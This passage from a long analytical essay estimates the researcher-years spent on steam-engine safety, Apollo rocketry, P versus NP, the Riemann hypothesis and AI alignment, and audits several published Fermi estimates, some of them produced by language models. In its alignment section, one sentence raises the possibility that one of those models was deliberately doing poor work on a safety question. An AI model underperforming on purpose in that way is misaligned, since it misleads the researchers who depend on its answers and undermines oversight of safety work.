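Even at 20%, each specialist would spend only 16 days a year on the problem. When a person contributes fewer than 20 days, the OECD recommends checking whether the contribution is large enough to include. A statistician who applied that threshold to a single problem could discard 4,000 researcher-years of work.

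The work is unlikely to be so evenly spread, which makes the attention share hard to measure. A share of 1% could mean that ten people give the problem all their research time and the other 990 ignore it. A survey of 50 randomly chosen specialists would then have about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and its results would wrongly suggest that nobody was working on the problem.

The attention share is also by far the largest source of error in the total. Going from 1% to 20% multiplies the result by 20. The research share matters much less. Replacing 40% with the Norwegian figures of 25% for professors of mathematics and natural science, or 43% for the research-oriented positions together, changes the result by a factor of only 1.7 from low to high. Suppose the number of specialists is uncertain by a factor of two from low to high. If the three errors are independent and their ranges are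 equally likely to contain the true values, the attention share accounts for this fraction of the variance in the logarithm of the total:

$$\frac{(\ln 20)^2}{(\ln 20)^2 + (\ln 1.7)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 0.92$$

Using the much wider British range for research time, from 14% to 50%, still leaves the attention share responsible for about 81%.

For some problems, even 1% may be too high. If ten of the 1,000 specialists spent a tenth of their research time trying to prove a conjecture and nobody else did, its share would be 0.1%. Also counting everyone who proved results that depend on the conjecture could make the share many times larger, even if none of them spent any time trying to prove it.

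More precise surveys of how academics divide their weeks would therefore do little to improve these estimates. It would help more to ask a large sample of specialists how many days they spent on a particular problem in the past year, with a clear rule for which work to include. Epoch AI's ratings of how many mathematicians have tried each of its problems help estimate the number of people, but not how long they spent.

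## Published estimates for steam engines, Apollo, P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis

Very few people have estimated the total work behind a particular problem, and their estimates are rough. Most come from Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*. Dearnaley asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 for a Fermi estimate of the work on steam-engine safety, and used Opus again for rocketry and P versus NP. A Fermi estimate calculates an unmeasured quantity from rough guesses about its parts. When he asked several models a similar question about AI alignment, some of their ranges barely overlapped, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than any one range suggests. He published the guesses behind the steam and rocketry estimates, so readers can check them.

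### Steam-engine safety

People had fairly effective steam engines long before they had safe ones, which let Dearnaley separate the safety work from the rest. He counted people whose main job was improving safety and left out those who merely had to follow safety rules. His count covers the period from around 1700, when the first ideas about steam power appeared, to around 1900, when he judges that engines had become reasonably safe. The last column below shows each of his ranges divided by the length of its period.

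| Period | Work | Person-years | Average FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | Early inventors, safety share only | 100–300 | 1–3 |
| 1820–1880 | Thermodynamics | 500–1,200 | 8–20 |
| 1850–1900 | Safety research and codes | 2,000–8,000 | 40–160 |
| 1855–1900 | Boiler inspectors | 10,000–20,000 | 220–440 |
| Stated total | | 15,000–30,000 | 75–150 |

The rows add up to between 12,600 and 29,500, so the stated total rounds the low end up by about a fifth, which is harmless in an estimate this loose. The row for inspectors is a bigger problem, because it makes up between two thirds and four fifths of the total and contradicts its own note. The note gives "500–1,500 inspectors × 45 years", which comes to between 22,500 and 67,500 person-years. Even the low end of that is above the high end of the row's range.

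Growth in the number of inspectors might explain part of the gap. If the number rose steadily from almost none in 1855 to between 500 and 1,500 in 1900, the total would be about 11,000 to 34,000 person-years, which overlaps the range in the table. But the note multiplies the headcount by the full 45 years, and the essay doesn't indicate which calculation Opus used.

It is also doubtful that inspectors belong in a count of research, since they mostly applied existing knowledge to one boiler after another. They fit Dearnaley's rule, because safety was their whole job, and their records may have helped engineers learn why boilers failed. Still, a year of inspecting boilers is very different from a year of mathematical research, and counting both puts them on the same scale.

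Without inspectors, the remaining rows total 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, with a midpoint of about 5,000. With inspectors at the full headcount in the note, the total is 25,100 to 77,000, with a midpoint of about 44,000. The rows as printed have a midpoint of about 19,000. These midpoints are geometric means, which suit ranges this wide. Opus estimated that P versus NP has taken 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far. Steam safety took about the same effort without inspectors, four or five times as much with the rows as printed, and ten times as much with inspectors at full headcount.

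The choice also affects the comparison Dearnaley cares about most, which is the date by which steam safety had absorbed as much work as alignment has so far. Using his middle estimate for alignment, about 10,000 person-years, that date falls in the 1880s. Without inspectors, the total for steam safety was still below 10,000 person-years in 1900.

It is also unclear how much work two of the smaller rows should include. The thermodynamics row covers Carnot, Joule, Clausius, Kelvin, Rankine and about 50 supporting scientists. Carnot wanted to know how much work an engine could get out of heat, not how to stop a boiler exploding. This is enabling work, and removing it takes another 500 to 1,200 person-years off the total. The row for research and codes mentions the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, but the society didn't issue its first code for building boilers until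 the mid-1910s. Counting up to that code would add at least another decade of work, when the field was at its largest.

### Rocketry through Apollo

For rocketry, Dearnaley found it too hard to separate safety from everything else needed to reach the Moon, so he asked for an estimate of all the work. The count starts with the rocket equation and includes foreign work only where it fed into the American programme, so it excludes most Soviet work.

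| Period | Work | Person-years | Average FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903–1945 | Early pioneers and theory | 250–350 | 6–8 |
| 1936–1945 | German V-2 programme | 3,000–5,250 | 330–580 |
| 1945–1960 | Post-war American rockets and missiles | 86,000–113,000 | 5,700–7,500 |
| 1958–1972 | NASA, including Mercury, Gemini and Apollo | 3.2–3.6 million | 230,000–260,000 |
| Stated total | | 3.3–3.7 million | 48,000–54,000 |

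The rows add up correctly this time. The last row supplies 97% of the total, so the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on that row, which is the one with employment records.

The *NASA Historical Data Book*, posted online by NASA (2023), gives the number of people NASA and its contractors employed each June from 1960 to 1968. The number rose from 46,700 to a peak of 411,000 in 1965, then fell to 246,200. Counting each June figure as that year's person-years gives a total of 2.25 million. For the later years, NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* describes a peak workforce of 433,000, cut by 190,000 by 1969, which leaves 243,000. Assuming the workforce stayed at that level through 1972 adds just under a million person-years. This assumption is generous because the agency was shrinking. The years 1958 and 1959 add less than 100,000. The total is therefore between 3.2 and 3.3 million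 person-years, at the bottom of the range Opus gave.

Those figures cover all of NASA's work, including aeronautics, weather satellites and planetary probes. Human spaceflight accounted for 65 to 69% of the workforce between 1964 and 1968. *Moonport*, Benson and Faherty's history of the Apollo launch facilities, supports that share. It mentions peak Apollo employment of 300,000, and 69% of the 1965 peak is about 285,000. Applying the share to the whole period gives about 2.2 million person-years for Mercury, Gemini and Apollo together.

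Allocating staff in proportion to spending gives a lower figure. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that about half of each year's budget went directly to human spaceflight. The same share of staff would be 1.6 million person-years. Of the $23.6 billion that NASA spent on human spaceflight between 1959 and 1973, nearly $20 billion was for Apollo. However, James Webb, who ran the agency, stretched the definition of Apollo so that robotic Moon probes such as Ranger and Surveyor could count as support for it. Using his definition would add back part of the remaining workforce.

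So the row is probably too high by a factor of 1.5 to 2, which is a small error for estimates of this kind. A larger uncertainty is how many of these people were doing research. AP lists mechanics, divers, seamstresses and secretaries among the 400,000 people who put Apollo 11 on the Moon. The NASA tables show that 17.5% of the workforce, or about 66,000 people, were building facilities in 1964. That single year of construction work is more than twice the high end of Dearnaley's total for two centuries of steam-engine safety.

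Budget labels don't isolate the research, because NASA's "research and development" appropriation paid for more than 70% of the workforce and also bought the rockets. A count of scientists and engineers is more useful. They made up 21 to 26% of the workforce each year, with a much higher share among NASA's own staff (39% in 1965) than among contractors' staff (19%). From 1960 to 1968 they add up to about 525,000 person-years across all programmes. Applying the 1968 share to the remaining years of the full period raises this to about 800,000. Human spaceflight took roughly 65% of that, or half a million. Adding the three earlier rows of the table in full brings the total for rocketry to about 600,000, roughly a sixth of the published figure.

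Even that count isn't limited to researchers, because NASA's definition of aerospace scientists and engineers includes people working in operations. There is also a case for counting some of the builders. The OECD classes building and testing a prototype as R&D, and the Saturn V that carried Apollo to the Moon flew only 13 times, so each rocket was fairly close to a prototype. The people who machined its fuel valves were therefore helping to test the design.

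The count of everyone on Apollo's payroll is the right one for estimating what another Apollo would cost. The count of scientists and engineers is better for comparing Apollo with a mathematical conjecture, because the total for mathematicians also leaves out support workers.

On the published figures, rocketry took about 170 times as much work as steam-engine safety. Counting only scientists and engineers for rocketry and leaving out inspectors for steam lowers the ratio only to about 120, because both totals shrink by a similar factor. The rocketry change alone would lower it to 30, and the steam change alone would raise it to 700. Dearnaley's statement that Apollo was a couple of orders of magnitude bigger therefore holds up, although he compares all the work on rocketry with just the safety work on steam engines.

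### P versus NP

Dearnaley puts the total for P versus NP at 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, without a breakdown by period. Dearnaley says the figure depends mostly on how much credit goes to neighbouring work in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

Spread evenly over 55 years, the total comes to 55 to 110 FTE. If each person has 40% of their time for research, that is 140 to 270 people who have researched nothing else since 1971. The effort surely wasn't even, since complexity theory was a small field in the 1970s. If the effort grew at 4.3% a year, the formula for steady growth implies that the problem now occupies 140 to 285 FTE, or about 350 to 700 people who research nothing else.

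That is very hard to believe as a count of direct work. The specialists who discussed the Riemann hypothesis and the Collatz conjecture said their colleagues mostly avoid famous problems, so P versus NP would have to be an exception for the count to be right. The estimate is more plausible if most of it is enabling work, done by people who study what computers can and cannot do efficiently and would be pleased if their results eventually helped. In that case, even the low end of 3,000 is probably too high for attempts on the problem itself.

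Some of the direct work on P versus NP has established three barriers, known as relativization, natural proofs and algebrization, each of which rules out a broad family of proof methods. This work counts toward the total effort like any other, although it only shows which methods won't succeed. Dearnaley regards it as progress, and guesses "very arbitrarily" that a solution will have taken between 6,000 and 60,000 person-years in total. If the low and high ends of that range correspond to those of the estimate for work so far, the work is between a tenth and a half done.

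His conclusion that P versus NP belongs in the same range as steam-engine safety depends on that guess and on counting the boiler inspectors. The geometric mean of 6,000 and 60,000 is about 19,000, which matches the printed steam rows. Without the inspectors, P versus NP would need nearly four times as much work as steam safety did.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The only published figure for the Riemann hypothesis is a guess on Physics Forums. In *Fermi estimate of the week*, CRGreathouse asked how many hours people had spent on the problem since 1859. Someone who admitted to knowing "pretty much nothing about it" guessed 600,000 hours up to 1900, 1.7 million from 1901 to 1950 and 2.8 million since then. The total of 5.1 million hours is about 2,500 researcher-years at 2,000 hours a year, or about 3,200 at 1,600 hours a year.

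This guess deserves little weight. It implies about 7 FTE in the nineteenth century, 17 in the first half of the twentieth and 20 to 28 after that, depending on when the reply was written. It places 55% of the work after 1950, which is about the split that steady growth of around 1% a year would give. That is far slower than the growth of mathematics, and close to the rate for famous problems inferred from the dates of solved conjectures.

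The formula gives an independent figure. Agustín-Aquino's sample put 1.75% of mathematicians in number theory, which would be about 3,400 of the 192,000 authors whom Grossman counted in the 1990s. Suppose there are 5,000 number theorists now, with 40% of their time for research. That makes 2,000 FTE of research a year. If they gave 1% of it to direct attempts on the hypothesis, the effort in 2026 was 20 FTE. With growth of 1% a year since 1859,

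$$E = \frac{20}{0.01}\left(1 - e^{-0.01 \times 167}\right) \approx 1{,}600$$

The table shows the result for other growth rates and attention shares.

| Attention share in 2026 | FTE in 2026 | 1% growth | 2% growth | 4.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 160 | 96 | 46 |
| 1% | 20 | 1,600 | 960 | 460 |
| 5% | 100 | 8,100 | 4,800 | 2,300 |

If effort grew 1% a year, the forum's estimate of 2,500 researcher-years requires about 31 FTE working on the hypothesis this year, or 1.5% of all research in number theory. At 4.3% growth, it requires about 108 FTE, equivalent to 270 number theorists doing no other research. The first figure is possible, but the second conflicts with specialists' accounts of how little time they gave the hypothesis. The forum's guess could well be right to within a factor of a few if effort grew slowly. But nobody has measured the share of number theory research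 spent on the hypothesis, and uncertainty about that share alone can change the estimate fiftyfold.

The estimate of 2,500 researcher-years covers human work up to the AI proof of November 2026. People had not found a proof by then, and nobody can know how much more work they would have needed to find one without AI.

### Years against researcher-years

The table lists the four cases by age, with each case's rank in brackets. The last column counts only the work that most resembles research, so it excludes inspectors for steam and includes only scientists and engineers from 1958 on for rocketry. The Riemann hypothesis entry assumes a 1% attention share and growth of 1 to 2%. The P versus NP entry is the low end of the published range, used as an upper limit on direct work.

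| Problem | Calendar years | Published estimate, person-years | Narrower count, researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | 200 (1st) | 15,000–30,000 (2nd) | 2,600–9,500 |
| Riemann hypothesis, 1859–2026 | 167 (2nd) | about 2,500, a guess (4th) | 960–1,600 |
| Rocketry through Apollo, 1903–1972 | 69 (3rd) | 3.3–3.7 million (1st) | about 600,000 |
| P versus NP, 1971–2026, still open | 55 (4th) | 3,000–6,000 (3rd) | at most about 3,000 |

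All four problems change places when ranked by researcher-years instead of elapsed time. Rocketry moves from third to first, and the Riemann hypothesis drops from second to fourth. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for more than twice as long as rocketry took, but has received less than a thousandth of the work.

Only rocketry's first place in the new ranking is secure. Even its narrower count is about eight times the largest possible total for steam safety, counting every inspector in full. The other three problems are too close to rank. P versus NP is ahead of the Riemann hypothesis by less than the likely error in either figure, and steam safety is clearly ahead of P versus NP only if inspectors are included.

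A problem's age also depends heavily on the historian's somewhat arbitrary choice of start date. The years from 1700 to 1820 make up 60% of the steam engine's two centuries but contain about 1% of the work. The years before 1945 make up about 60% of rocketry's history and contain less than 0.2% of the work. Dating rocketry from 1945 would cut its age from 69 years to 27 and leave the total effort almost unchanged.

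The two engineering projects had reached their goals by the end of the period counted. The figures for the two mathematical problems cover only the work people did before they stopped or before today, so they are minimums for what a human solution would take. If P versus NP takes 60,000 person-years, the top of Dearnaley's guess, it will rank second, ahead of steam-engine safety, with a tenth of the work that scientists and engineers put into reaching the Moon.

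## How much work has gone into AI alignment

Work on AI alignment is easier to count than work on a mathematical conjecture in one respect, because many of the people who do it full time belong to organisations dedicated to it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) lists these organisations, with the year each one started and an estimate of its full-time equivalent staff (FTE). The list covers AI safety, which is wider than alignment and includes work such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

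The first version of the survey listed 70 technical organisations with about 620 active FTE in 2025. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the yearly figures since 2010 and found growth of 21% a year. A reader then noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced both rows with one of 30 FTE, which reduced the active technical total to 604. Another 45 organisations, with 489 FTE, do non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy.

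### From a headcount to cumulative effort

The formula for steady growth turns the headcount into a total. Growth of 21% a year is a continuous rate of ln 1.21, or about 0.191, so

$$E \approx \frac{620}{0.191} \approx 3{,}250 \text{ researcher-years}$$

With the corrected 604 FTE, the result is about 3,170.

The table of organisations also allows a direct sum. Multiplying each organisation's FTE by the number of years from its start to 2025, or to its closure, gives these totals for the corrected table:

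| Organisations that started in | FTE | Researcher-years by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 50 | 880 |
| 2011–2019 | 84 | 721 |
| 2020–2021 | 130 | 540 |
| 2022–2025 | 365 | 716 |
| Total | 629 | 2,857 |

The FTE column includes 25 people at three groups that closed in 2024. Counting Apart Research twice would raise the total to about 2,920. The same calculation for the non-technical organisations gives about 2,400 researcher-years.

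The two methods agree closely, but both depend on a questionable assumption. McAleese assumed that every organisation has had its current number of staff since the year it started. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010, when the company was new, which adds up to 450 researcher-years, nearly a sixth of the total. The assumption also affects the growth formula, because overstating the early years makes growth look slower, and slower growth implies more past work.

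A reader who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people researching catastrophic risks from AI, compared with about 50 in the survey's model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested that a more realistic model might start each organisation with one FTE and grow it linearly to its present size, although this would be wrong for groups that grew quickly and then levelled off. Applied to the corrected table, that model gives about 1,570 researcher-years, a little over half the direct sum.

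The organisations in the table had probably done between 1,600 and 3,200 researcher-years of technical work by 2025. If they kept growing at 21% a year, they added about 670 more in the twelve months after the survey came out in September 2025.

### Who is missing from the survey

Readers of the survey thought it missed a lot of people. One objected that it counts only staff at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work under another name. The same reader said it also missed Chinese groups, and estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 FTE of technical staff, compared with 10 in the table.

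McAleese accepted the main point. He was using the number of people at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field, which leaves out people such as a language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

Other errors make the estimate too high. The non-technical table lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTE, but a member of the centre thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to risks from very advanced AI.

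Another commenter tried to infer the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions. His 2022 survey implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the new one implied more than 100. If he keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the present figure is probably too low by 50 to 100%. But part of the revision comes from the switch from straight-line growth to constant staff, which raises the figures for early years even if the list of organisations stays the same.

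The count is more clearly incomplete for the large AI companies. The table gives Anthropic 40 technical FTE, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. When one reader expressed surprise at these figures, McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and could be missing many staff who work on safety some of the time.

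Headcounts from 2026 are much higher. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

Replacing the 85 people McAleese counts at these companies with those 373 raises his active total from 604 to about 890, an increase of 48%, which is close to the low end of the commenter's guess. But the two counts use different definitions. In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which covers the dispute over OpenAI, Zico Kolter, a member of the company's board, also puts its safety staff at about 200. He describes teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, writing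 the specification of how models should behave, and investigations. Only some of this work is research, and only one of the teams is called alignment. So 200 is surely too high for a count of OpenAI's alignment researchers, though McAleese's 15 may be too low.

Deciding who belongs in such a count is also getting harder. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026. At Google DeepMind, the alignment team did much of the company's work on severe risks in 2024. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that a huge number of teams across Google now share that work. The alignment team used to avoid problems that were priorities for Gemini, Google's main model, because it thought they were a poor guide to future risks, but it now works closely with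 the Gemini developers on some of them. A count based on team names would miss a month that a Gemini engineer spent helping to make the model behave as intended.

### Academic work that helps without trying to

Counting academics could change the estimate much more than counting company staff, depending on what counts as safety work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition, under which a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with how people in the field tend to talk about the field. The definition is broad, but it would exclude a project that made image recognition more reliable purely to improve a product, even if the method later helped to align a far more capable system.

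In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Far fewer people worked explicitly on safety. Leech found 37 full-time researchers among those who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a specialist website, since late 2018, and a review of the year 2019 covered about 110 researchers.

Most academic work on AI has nothing to do with alignment, so Leech multiplied the headcount by a relevance share, which can be written as

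$$r = (c \times o + s) \times l$$

Here *c* is the fraction of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *o* is the fraction of that research that also helps make present systems safe. The fraction of AI research that works directly on the safety of present systems is *s*. Finally, *l* is the fraction of all this safety work that carries over to aligning much more advanced systems.

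Leech stressed that none of these values is obvious. Suppose 90% of the research is on capabilities and 5% of that also helps safety, another 5% of all research is directly on present-day safety, and a fifth of the safety work carries over. Then *r* = (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05) × 0.2 = 1.9%. If 90,000 academics have 40% of their time for research, they supply about 680 FTE of relevant work. Leech treated each unit of this work as 80% less effective than explicit alignment work, which makes it equivalent to about 140 FTE. McAleese's table lists about 150 FTE at organisations that existed in 2020, so on these inputs the two contributions are roughly equal. This matches Leech's conclusion that academia contributed at least as much as the explicit field, to within an order of magnitude.

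The result depends heavily on *l* because it multiplies everything else. Leech acknowledged that if work on present systems had a negligible effect on the long-term problem, the relevance of academic research would be near zero.

A reader who posts as Buck gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on something else would rarely help with its core problems. He also pointed out that Leech's list of useful academic contributions had nine entries from two decades, and he named two from the explicit field in a single year that seemed more significant. Leech answered that the nine were just examples he had come across. Buck guessed that the explicit field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the inputs above, that would make an hour of relevant academic work worth about a tenth of an hour of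 explicit work, a discount of 90% instead of 80%.

Another commenter suggested separating work that improves AI research in general from work on alignment itself. General work produces better tools and theory, but it helps any one problem less as the field branches out, and a hard problem far from what most of the field studies still needs people who work on it directly. The same distinction, between enabling and direct work, changed the total for Fermat's Last Theorem several hundredfold. Leech's estimate consists almost entirely of enabling work, so it shouldn't be compared with a count of direct attempts on a conjecture.

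The same inputs give a rough historical total. If relevant academic work grew by 11% a year, the rate Davidson expects for AI researchers, it reached about 1,150 FTE in 2025 and totaled about 11,000 researcher-years by then. With a relevance share of 5% instead of 1.9%, the total would be about 29,000. Both totals measure time worked and are not adjusted for how useful the work was.

### Dearnaley's wider count

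Dearnaley wanted a total to compare with those for steam-engine safety and rocketry. He started in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, and included safety and alignment work by independent researchers and by people at universities, companies, government institutes and non-profits. He counted anyone who spent more than a quarter of their time on the subject, in proportion to that time. He then asked language models for estimates.

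| Model | Basis of the estimate | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | McAleese's narrower criteria | 5,000–7,500 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Wider criteria, mainly McAleese's data | 3,500–7,900 |
| Claude 4.6 | Wider criteria, mainly McAleese's data | 3,800–12,600 |
| Claude Opus | Wider criteria, with more web research | 4,500–12,000 |
| Claude Opus, second attempt | Wider criteria, with more web research | 5,300–8,700 |
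| ChatGPT | Wider criteria, with more web research | 9,000–23,000 |
| ChatGPT, second attempt | Wider criteria, with more web research | 12,000–26,000 |

He added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research into how language models learn, which he compared to the thermodynamics behind steam safety. He then took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, which gave a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000.

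Dearnaley found no clear reason why ChatGPT's researched estimates were so much higher than Claude's. Most of the gap came from the multiplier each model applied to McAleese's numbers to allow for omissions and the wider criteria. The estimates range from 1.2 to 9 times the direct sum of about 2,860. He also considered the possibility that one of the models was deliberately doing poor work on a safety question.

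The estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. Widening the criteria can only add people, yet the lowest estimate under the wider criteria, 3,500, is well below Opus's minimum of 5,000 under the narrower ones. McAleese's technical table also doesn't support the 5,000 figure. Adding the non-technical organisations brings the sum to about 5,200, so Opus may have included them.

The range of 3,600 to 27,000 is therefore best read as several guesses that all rely on one survey. The middle of the range is still believable, because doubling 2,860 to account for missing people gives about 5,700, and a fairly modest amount of relevant academic work would bring the total to 10,000.

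The width of the range matters less than it seems for Dearnaley's purpose. He estimates that rocketry passed 3,600 person-years around 1945, 10,000 around 1950 and 27,000 around 1954. In a field growing that fast, a sevenfold difference in estimated effort corresponds to only about nine years of development.

### Counting only foundational theory

Some people would not count most of this work. According to Dearnaley, those who compare alignment to P versus NP tend to believe that most current safety research won't help control a superintelligent system. They think a solution needs an abstract advance that at most a few people are working on, perhaps in decision theory or in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent can reason and pursue goals reliably.

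McAleese's table makes it possible to count roughly on those terms:

| Organisation | Years | FTE | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000–2024 | 10 | 240 |
| CORAL | 2017–2025 | 2 | 16 |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021–2025 | 4 | 16 |
| Dovetail Research | 2022–2025 | 5 | 15 |
| Orthogonal | 2023–2025 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | | 289 |

If growth was linear from one person, the total falls to about 165. MIRI accounts for more than four fifths of the larger figure, and its technical work ended in 2024 according to the table. The other four groups had a combined 12 FTE in 2025, or 2% of the technical field.

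The boundary is debatable here as well. Leech wrote in 2020 that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on machine learning. Excluding half its work from 2016 onwards would subtract 40 researcher-years. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford also did some foundational work, and including all its work would add 190. Academic decision theorists and independent researchers aren't in the table. A few hundred researcher-years is still a fair estimate for work by dedicated organisations.

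### The effect of the definition

| Work included | Researcher-years |
|---|---|
| Foundational theory at dedicated organisations | 165–290 |
| All technical work at the organisations McAleese lists | 1,600–3,200 |
| Technical and non-technical work at those organisations, direct sum | about 5,200 |
| Dearnaley's wider count | 3,600–27,000 |
| McAleese's technical organisations plus relevant academic work, if 1.9–5% of academic AI research is relevant | 14,000–32,000 |

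The totals range from a few hundred researcher-years to around 30,000, or about two orders of magnitude. Disagreement about the size and growth of the organisations in McAleese's table changes the technical total by a factor of two, and the possible undercount could change it by about another factor of two. Most of the range comes from disagreement about which research is relevant to alignment, which even a perfect census of the field would not resolve.

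The choice of definition also affects whether the lack of a solution is evidence that alignment is hard. If the relevant total is 10,000 researcher-years, a lot of work has not solved the problem, which is some evidence that it is large. Someone who counts only foundational theory can't use that evidence, because by their definition the problem has received little work, about 300 researcher-years, or perhaps a tenth of the low estimate for P versus NP. They need some other reason to think alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

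## Whether one researcher-year is worth the same as another

In a total of researcher-years, ten people working for one year count the same as one person working for ten. If these aren't equivalent, two problems with the same total could be at very different stages.

### The research model

Growth economics has a simple model for testing this assumption. If *A* is the existing stock of knowledge and *R* is the number of researchers, the rate of progress is

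$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

where δ is a constant. Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to particular technologies, such as computing hardware and medicine, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024).

The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2 to the power λ, so the pace doubles if λ is 1 and rises by only 41% if λ is 0.5. There is good reason to expect a value below 1, because two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. By contrast, doubling everything that goes into producing goods yields at least twice the goods, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay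 a technological singularity*.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. It is positive if they mainly give people better tools, negative if they mainly leave harder discoveries to make, and zero if the two effects cancel.

Suppose 100 people work on a problem for one year, and 10 people work on an identical problem for ten years. Both groups spend 100 researcher-years. The table shows how much progress each group makes, in units of what one person achieves in a year, with φ set to zero.

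| Group | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people for one year | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| 10 people for ten years | 10 × 10 = 100 | 3.16 × 10 = 31.6 |

If λ is 0.5, the small group makes about three times as much progress. Matching it in one year would take 1,000 people, which is ten times as many researcher-years.

A different φ would change how far each group gets, but not which one is ahead. For any φ other than 1, integrating the model over a period *T* gives

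$$A_T^{1-\varphi} - A_0^{1-\varphi} = (1-\varphi)\,\delta \int_0^T R^{\lambda}\,dt$$

Effort appears only in the integral of *R* to the power λ, so the group with the larger integral always ends up knowing more. If λ is 1, the integral is cumulative effort. Anyone who relies on cumulative effort, as Davidson does when he treats a percentage rise in researcher-years as one attempt at general AI, is in effect assuming that λ is 1.

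The equation also assumes that all the knowledge comes from people working on the problem. But they also use computers, theorems and techniques developed elsewhere, which makes recent researcher-years worth more than old ones. If outside advances made everyone 1% more productive each year, a researcher-year from a century ago would be worth 37% of one today. A 150-year-old problem with a constant ten FTE would have received 1,500 researcher-years, equivalent to about 780 at today's productivity.

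### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that the value of a researcher-year changes comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, and tracks this over time for various industries, products and firms.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as its main example. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity has thus fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years over roughly four decades.

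How much a researcher-year is worth depends on how progress is measured. Measured in doublings of chip density, one researcher-year from the early 1970s equals 18 recent ones. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether doublings should be the benchmark. Doubling every two years for four decades multiplies density about a million times, so measured by transistors added to a chip, the average researcher now achieves more than 50,000 times as much as in the early 1970s. Neither unit is obviously right for a conjecture, which is either proved or not.

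The choice of unit also affects φ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a way to measure the return to research when technology and research effort both grow at steady rates. In the notation used here,

$$\frac{\text{growth rate of technology}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi}$$

Chip density grew at a continuous rate of about 35% a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year. Density grew about 5 times as fast, which implies a φ of about 0.8 if λ is 1. For the whole US economy from 1930 to 2015, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an estimate equivalent to a φ of −2.1, also with λ at 1. Its formula uses β for 1 − φ, as does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Doubling the level of technology requires increasing cumulative research effort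 by about 15% if φ is 0.8, and more than eightfold if φ is −2.1.

Neither figure shows whether λ is 1, because growth rates can be used to estimate only the ratio. Research productivity could have fallen because good ideas ran out or because more people were duplicating one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this the main difficulty in estimating λ and assumes a value of 3/4, which moves φ to about −1.4. Because published estimates vary so widely, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines them in a meta-analysis.

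Trammell suggests an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate work. Every group would start from the same knowledge, which would make it easier to distinguish the loss from crowding from a shortage of good ideas.

### Crowding in large fields

Crowding can also slow a field by making new ideas harder to notice. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that readers who face too many papers rely on well-known ones. New ideas that arrive at the same time also compete for attention, so none may get enough to change the field.

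An analysis of 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects found that the ranking of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. In a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years had a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74.

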